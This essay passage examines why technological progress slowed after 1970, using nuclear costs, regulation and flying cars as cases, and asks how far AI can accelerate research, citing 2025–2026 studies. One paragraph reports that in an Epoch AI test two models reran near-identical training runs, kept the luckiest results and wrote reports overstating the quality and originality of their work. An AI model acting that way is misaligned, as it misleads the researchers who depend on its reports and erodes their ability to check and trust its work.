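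Demand for energy may also have become saturated. Americans spent 8.0% of GDP on energy in 1970, 13.7% in 1981 and only 5.9% in 1999. If high prices had been holding back demand, energy use per person should have grown strongly once energy became cheap again, but it rose by only about 0.7% a year between 1983 and 2000 and never regained its 1979 peak. By then, most households probably had about as much heating, lighting and driving as they wanted.

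Hall's defenders can reply that people had no use for more energy because the machines that needed it did not exist. Crawford suggests that computing was the only technological revolution of the past fifty years because it was the only one that could run on 1970s power sources. This is possible, but new technology also creates demand for energy. The EIA expects American electricity demand to grow faster through 2027 than at any time since 2000, mostly because of data centres, even though electricity did not become much cheaper first.

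### Bits, atoms and the number of fronts

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, draws a similar contrast between computing and the physical world. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, an interview with Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". He estimated that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug approved cost about $1 billion. He also thinks that failure in a field leads to more failure, because talented students avoid fields with few successes, such as nuclear engineering.

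Computing and transport also differ in their physical limits. Engineers can make transistors smaller, but an airliner has to be large enough to carry passengers, so computing would probably have improved much faster than transport under identical rules. We therefore can't determine how much regulation matters by comparing the two. Comparing the same technology in different countries is a better test.

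Crawford bases his case for stagnation on how many fields were advancing at once. In the century or so before 1970, manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, communication and medicine all went through overlapping revolutions. Since then, he argues, only information technology has gone through one. Thiel says much the same in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, where he recalls that in 1967 the word "technology" also brought to mind rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and high-yield crops.

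The number of industries improving quickly matters because it is hard for one industry to make up for a slowdown in the rest. Suppose that five industries of equal size all improve by 3% a year, and then four of them slow to 1%. The fifth has to improve by 11% a year to keep the average at 3%. If the fifth accounts for only a twentieth of spending, it has to improve by 41% a year. Computing has improved that fast at times, but its share of the economy shrinks if its price falls faster than people buy more of it.

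Counting the fronts on which technology is advancing takes judgement. Solar panels, batteries, DNA sequencing and reusable rockets are all physical technologies that have improved quickly since 1970. Crawford could fairly answer that none has yet changed daily life as much as electric light or the car did. But electric light and the car also took decades to spread, so anyone counting revolutions will tend to miss the latest ones.

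### Public money for research

Hall also blames the way governments pay for science. His main example is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme of about $500 million that began under President Clinton. By his account, researchers in neighbouring fields relabelled their work as nanotechnology to get the money, then attacked the original goal of building things atom by atom. He adds that federal funding for civilian research rose at about the time technology slowed. He also cites an OECD study in which economic growth had a correlation of 0.26 with private research spending and −0.37 with government research spending.

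These correlations are weak evidence, because governments may spend more on research where private industry is struggling. The timing does not clearly support Hall either. Total federal spending on research and development peaked at nearly 2% of GDP in the mid-1960s and is now well under 1%. Human space flight slowed after Apollo because its public funding fell.

Thiel objects to how officials choose projects. He says that in the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon's research agency relied on one person who knew twenty excellent scientists and simply gave them money. Formal applications and peer review replaced this method in the 1970s, and he thinks they favour conventional work. The idea is plausible, but he doesn't compare the results of the two methods.

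### Why nuclear power became expensive

Nuclear power is the best test of Hall's thesis, because many countries built similar reactors under different rules. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. The Breakthrough Institute published a summary under the same title. Liu, He and colleagues added data on China in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025). The table shows construction costs adjusted for inflation, excluding interest.

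| Country | Change in construction cost per kilowatt | How the country built |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s | Many utilities, varied designs, changing rules |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | One state utility, reactors in series, several changes of design |
| South Korea | Fell continuously, according to its utility | One utility, foreign designs first and its own later |
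| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then roughly stable | State companies, stable rules, more and more parts made at home |

American nuclear construction costs rose fastest in the 1970s. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows that construction also took longer. Plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but 150 to 200 months was common by the end of the 1970s.

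Most of the extra money went on labour, especially engineers, managers and inspectors. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to plants that were already under construction. Builders then had to redesign or tear out finished work. In a 1980 survey, construction workers on nuclear plants said they lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work.

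Estimates of regulation's share of the cost increase vary. A 1980 study found that new rules had raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. A later study by Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed at least 30% of the increase between 1976 and 1988 to regulation. Some of the rules were sensible. Designers had not considered earthquakes, for example, until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault.

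Hall claims that the cost of nuclear plants fell by about 25% for each doubling of capacity in the 1950s and 1960s, until Carter created the Department of Energy in 1977. But costs and construction times were rising years before 1977, and the department does not license civilian reactors. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, also object to using the earliest plants as evidence. Many were demonstration reactors with a small fraction of later reactors' output, so their falling costs are weak evidence of what a full-size reactor should cost.

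Thiel instead attributes the decline to fear of nuclear proliferation. India tested a nuclear bomb in 1974 after receiving reactor technology from Canada and the United States, and Thiel believes the real purpose of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, was to stop weapons from spreading. This fear may have added to the industry's difficulties, but it cannot explain the delays that began before the test. A 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews had already led the NRC's predecessor to suspend licensing for 18 months.

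### What France and South Korea add

France avoided much of the American disruption. The 58 reactors it built between 1970 and 2000 took an average of 2.6 years less to build than American ones. The head of the state utility, EDF, recalled that engineers with a good idea had to save it for the next series, because "right now, we change nothing". Experience tended to make later reactors of a given type cheaper than the first, but costs rose whenever EDF introduced a new type, cancelling out those gains.

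South Korea seems to have kept more of the benefit of experience, but Koomey and colleagues warn that its cost figures come from the national utility and that nobody has independently audited them. Some outside evidence also suggests that experience helped. When the Korean utility built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, the project went about 25% over budget, while the latest two American reactors cost more than twice their original estimate. The fourth Emirati reactor cost half as much as the first.

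Koomey and colleagues' other main objection is that these comparisons leave out interest, which matters more the longer construction takes. If a company spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, its total cost is higher by a factor of

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

Interest at 7% adds about 20% to the cost of a plant that takes 5 years to build and about 77% to the cost of one that takes 15. Cost figures that exclude interest therefore understate how much delays cost American utilities.

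Nuclear power supports part of Hall's thesis. Unstable rules badly damaged the industry in the United States, and countries with stable rules and repeated designs did better. But costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power. The US Navy has built about 500 reactor cores and reuses its designs, yet it has never made a nuclear ship cheaper to build than a conventional one.

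Better regulation would probably not have made electricity almost free either. Construction accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so halving construction costs would make it 30–40% cheaper. The price of solar modules has fallen by that much every four or five years.

### Why did so many countries slow down together?

Productivity growth fell after 1973 in western Europe and Japan as well as in the United States, which is evidence against the claim that American regulators and lawyers caused the slowdown. France has obtained most of its electricity since the 1980s from nuclear power, the source Hall recommends, but its productivity growth slowed too. Smith, writing in Asia Times, notes that French electricity costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 18 cents in the United States. These retail prices include taxes and network costs, but they don't suggest that French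 power is unusually cheap.

Defenders of the thesis reply that rich countries shared the change in attitudes. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) quotes an argument that democracies gave up Moon landings, supersonic travel and new nuclear plants in the same period, and that the modern West had never before abandoned so many capabilities. A shared culture could explain the common timing, but so could the oil shocks, which hit every oil-importing country at once. The Soviet Union also withdrew its supersonic airliner and stagnated, without a comparable environmental movement or liability lawyers, but its economy had many other problems.

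Regulation also doesn't easily explain why progress became harder in lightly regulated fields. Chip designers faced few of the rules that Hall and Thiel complain about, yet sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Thiel calls the exhaustion of easy ideas the "nature" explanation for stagnation, but he prefers "nurture", meaning a more cautious and bureaucratic culture. Crawford allows for both in *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*.

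Regulation probably explains a large part of why American nuclear power stalled. It explains less about why airliners don't fly faster, because fuel costs would have kept them below the speed of sound on most routes even without the ban on supersonic flight over land. Nobody has shown that such effects account for most of the slowdown across the economy.

### Flying cars and electric air taxis

Engineers have built working flying cars since the 1930s, and Hall blames the Depression, the Second World War and then regulation for their failure to spread. The Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, won official approval seven years after its first flight. Its inventor, Molt Taylor, was still negotiating with Ford about mass production in 1975. By Taylor's own account, federal agencies opposed the plan because they could not handle the air traffic if everybody had one. Their worry was reasonable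 before computers could manage thousands of small aircraft over a city.

Smith doubts that many people want a flying car. For short trips an ordinary car is cheaper and easier to park, and for long ones an airliner is faster. A flying car would be quickest between about 150 and 500 miles, but few people travel such distances often enough to justify owning one. Hall expects shops and resorts to open farther away once people can fly to them. Smith answers that nobody will build them until many people own flying cars, and that few people will buy a flying car until those destinations exist.

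The electric air taxis now in development cannot yet cover most of those distances. A battery does not get lighter as it empties, so the range equation for an electric aircraft has no logarithm:

range = e × f × η × (L/D) / g,

where e is the energy stored per kilogram of battery, f is the battery's share of the aircraft's weight, η is the efficiency of the motors and propellers, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a good battery (250 watt-hours per kilogram) making up 30% of the weight, an efficiency of 80% and a lift-to-drag ratio of 12, the range is about 260 km, or 160 miles. Vertical take-off, landing and reserves use up a good part of that. Flying 500 miles would take a battery that stored more than three times as much energy per kilogram.

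Regulators have begun to allow air taxis. China certified a pilotless two-seat aircraft made by EHang in October 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed the first operators to carry paying passengers. Smith describes EHang's service as niche and authorised at only a few locations. In October 2024 the FAA issued rules for training pilots and operating aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. By the end of 2025 it had not certified an electric air taxi for commercial service, but a federal programme announced that September allows trial operations before certification is complete.

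Cars that can both drive and fly are even rarer. Slovakia certified the AirCar, which has folding wings, in January 2022, and its maker has since suggested a price of $800,000 or more. Few people could afford one at that price, even if every country approved it.

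## Could AI make research faster than it was in the twentieth century?

Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress needs ever more research effort, which AI could supply. Companies can install computers much faster than universities can train scientists. The effect on technology depends on how much of the research computers can do and how long the rest takes.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

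Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the economics in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat research as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do, and ask whether plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a discovery needs both analysis and experiments. If one can largely replace the other, output might be the square root of analysis × experiments, and 100 times as much analysis would multiply it by 10. If they are hard to replace, output might instead be

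output = 1 / (0.5/analysis + 0.5/experiments).

In that case 100 times as much analysis multiplies output by only 1.98, and no amount of analysis can more than double it. Aghion and colleagues suspect that much of the economy works this way, so that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

The same arithmetic applies to time. If AI makes half of a project instantaneous, the other half takes as long as before, so the project runs at most twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

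speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if those tasks run 10 times faster | Speed-up if they become instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating the last tasks speeds up research the most. Automating 60% of the work instead of 50% raises the limit on research speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while automating 95% instead of 90% raises it from 10 to 20 times. Continual automation can therefore produce steady growth. If the share of research done by humans halved every five years, research speed could double every five years, which is equivalent to effort growing by about 15% a year. In Bloom and colleagues' model of the American economy, that would support productivity growth of about 4% a year, compared with 1% since 2019.

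Complete automation could make growth accelerate, because better technology would then produce more research effort. Suppose each doubling of technology multiplies machine research effort by 2^λ. Putting this into Bloom and colleagues' equation gives

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(λ − β),

where A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, growth keeps speeding up and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, as Stine's speed curve did in 1982. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though machines do everything.

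For chips, β is only about 0.2. A computer with twice as many transistors can do roughly twice as much automated research, so λ is about 1, which exceeds β. In theory, then, fully automated chip research would accelerate. But a silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through a modern factory, so an engineer who has to test each complete chip before designing the next can run only about four experiments a year, however fast the design work is. For the whole American economy, β is about 3.4, so growth would accelerate only if each doubling of productivity multiplied research effort by more than about 10.6.

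Nobody has measured these numbers well for AI research. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate over how far a million automated researchers would speed up AI rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. Experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how far the automation could go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

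### How much time does AI save scientists?

Scientists report that AI saves them a useful but modest amount of time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 American and British researchers. Those surveyed said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving 7 hours means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

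Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. They used much weaker models than today's, but the trial shows how poorly people can judge their own speed.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much Claude could speed up research if scientists used it fully. The study covers 207,000 research sessions. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告*, it divides science into 7,262 tasks and draws on a survey of 528 researchers. It finds that AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new research project, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. If the remaining hours stayed the same, research would run 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast, with a median of 1.6. Output would roughly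 double in statistics and computer science. In a scenario where AI automates the whole process, the increase is up to 16-fold.

These figures describe potential rather than results, and they come from the company that sells the product. Use of AI is also very uneven. 新智元 reports that computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for about a third of the research sessions on Anthropic's programming tool. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

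Many scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that the tasks AI does poorly still hold back discovery. Laboratory work is one of these tasks, as Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A scientist who has ten times as many ideas but can't test more of them than before benefits only by choosing better ones to test.

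### Evidence from AI companies

AI research should be among the easiest kinds to automate, because most of it takes place on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has happened. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They compared how quickly the company's models had improved since October 2025 with the rate over the previous 19 months, using an index that combines many tests of ability.

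The index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

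Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the conclusions. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and doubling the points gained each year need not double useful progress. Even so, the result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

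OpenAI has published figures on its own research. By August 2026 its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were running for 3.1 workdays for every day that its researchers worked, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). A later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often they succeeded without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* gives these results:

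| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for watching training runs for problems. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents could do as much with 60% of its people, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. This figure is based on a hypothetical question, but it is close to METR's estimate.

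In its September report, OpenAI predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit further progress, much as Aghion and colleagues' model implies. OpenAI also warns that computing power may matter more as other constraints weaken.

Agents have done much worse when asked to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a better way to train a language model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

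Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, then wrote reports that made their work look better and more original than it was. People would have to check everything, which would add back some of the work that automation removes. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. Epoch AI tested only one invention, and AI companies have released stronger models since. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports similar findings. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

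Research could become twice as fast despite these failures. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the problems and judge the results, while agents do much of the programming in between. Automating half of the work would be enough, according to the formula above.

### Why mathematics moved first

AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The same month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows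 exponentially with the problem's size. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Mathematics suits AI because it needs no laboratory. A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before, and a computer can check this when the proof is written in a language such as Lean. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day. A wrong attempt uses only computing time, so a model can make thousands. Testing a drug, however, may mean following patients for five years, no matter how quickly AI designed it.

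Automatic checking also helps companies train their models, because a model can practise on problems and learn from its mistakes without a person checking each answer. Epoch AI found that AI's abilities clearly began to improve faster from about 2024, but mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Proofs can improve technology, most directly when they contain a better algorithm. But the lack of a proof was holding back few machines. Engineers already calculate the air flow around a wing as accurately as they need, and a complete theory of the underlying equations would not reduce wave drag. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, but much weaker evidence about how soon people will travel faster or pay less for electricity.

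### A century of progress in a decade?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade by greatly increasing the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the number of AI workers companies can run is growing about 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and each chip can run more copies as software improves. Once AI can do what human researchers do, total research effort would soon become enormous, even if the number of AI workers grew much more slowly than it does now.

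A century of productivity growth at 1% a year multiplies productivity by 2.7. In Bloom and colleagues' model, achieving that in ten years would take ten times today's research effort at the start and, because ideas get harder to find, about 300 times by the end. If AI effort grew 25-fold a year after matching human effort, it would pass the 300-fold level in less than two years.

The weak point is the assumption that all parts of research speed up together. Research can't become ten times faster if more than 10% of the work still takes as long as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and construction will slow some fields, but they expect AI to compensate by choosing experiments better, replacing some with simulations, and eventually running robots that build laboratories and factories.

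Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which also had enormous effects, but over decades. They distinguish improvements in AI from the development of useful products and from the slow changes organisations must make to benefit from those products. They expect safety rules and real-world testing to slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people. Driverless cars fit this account. Google began its project in 2009, and 17 years later its taxis provide only a tiny share of American trips.

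The two forecasts differ most over machines that people have to build, test and certify. An airliner might take four years to design, three to build and three to test and certify. If AI made the design instant, the programme would still take six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the six years to shrink slowly, partly because regulators and airlines would want evidence from real flights. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's schedule, the whole programme would have to take about a year.

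A manufacturer with enough money could save some of that time by running many tests at once. For example, seven aircraft flying five hours a day could complete Concorde's 5,000 hours of test flights in less than five months. But steps that depend on one another, such as finding a crack, redesigning the part and testing it again, have to be done in order. The manufacturer also can't control how quickly regulators act, as the long wait for an international standard on quiet supersonic flight shows.

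Even after a new aircraft model is finished, airlines adopt it slowly. If airliners last 25 years and airlines replace them at an even rate, a new model that won every order would need more than 12 years to make up half the fleet. AI could therefore improve record performance quickly while service for ordinary passengers changes little.

Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both forecasts. AI has advanced rapidly in mathematics and programming and seems to be speeding up its own development, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. But the measured gains in research speed are mostly between 1.2-fold and 2-fold, far below tenfold, and the backlog of untested hypotheses is the kind of obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For physical technologies over the next ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is better supported. It would become much less convincing if robots began to build and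 run laboratories with little human help.

### Money, chips and electricity

Airliners stopped getting faster because each further gain cost more than passengers would pay. AI could slow down for a similar reason, since most of the growth in the computing power used to train it has come from spending more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Fortune reported plans to invest as much as $740 billion in 2026, up to 80% more. AI data centres are the main reason for the rise, though some of the money is for other things.

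Another four years of 80% growth would bring the total to about $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current American GDP. Growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. Furman estimates that the extra spending on American data centres is 1.3% of GDP, compared with about 0.75% for NASA's entire budget at the height of Apollo.

Apollo's funding fell once the United States had won the race to the Moon, whereas AI companies are spending in the hope of profit and could continue for as long as investors expect one. Investors' confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. According to The Next Web, the building boom had led Alphabet and Meta to spend more cash than their businesses brought in. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter in October and November.

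The use of AI in research cannot keep growing at its recent rate either. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In October, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay. After twelve more doublings, it would be worth nearly $10 million a day per researcher.

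Electricity could become a limit even if money does not. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the energy efficiency of chips improves by about 26%. Each year's new chips therefore need about twice as much power as the previous year's. If one year's chips need 20 gigawatts, those sold four years later would need 320, or about two-thirds of the average electricity use of the United States. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and so do chip factories, as the memory shortage has shown.

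Public opposition may add to the delay, as it did with sonic booms. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Developers can move to places that want data centres, but moving takes time and good sites are limited. An airline flying across a whole country did not have that option.

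AI would probably keep improving if spending stopped growing, just as airliners became cheaper to run after their speeds levelled off. Training computation now grows fivefold a year. With a constant budget, it would grow only about 26% a year, as chips get cheaper. If better algorithms also make each unit of computation three times as effective every year, the combined growth would fall from 15-fold a year to about 3.8-fold, which means doubling every six months instead of every three. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, or smaller if AI takes over more of the work of finding them.
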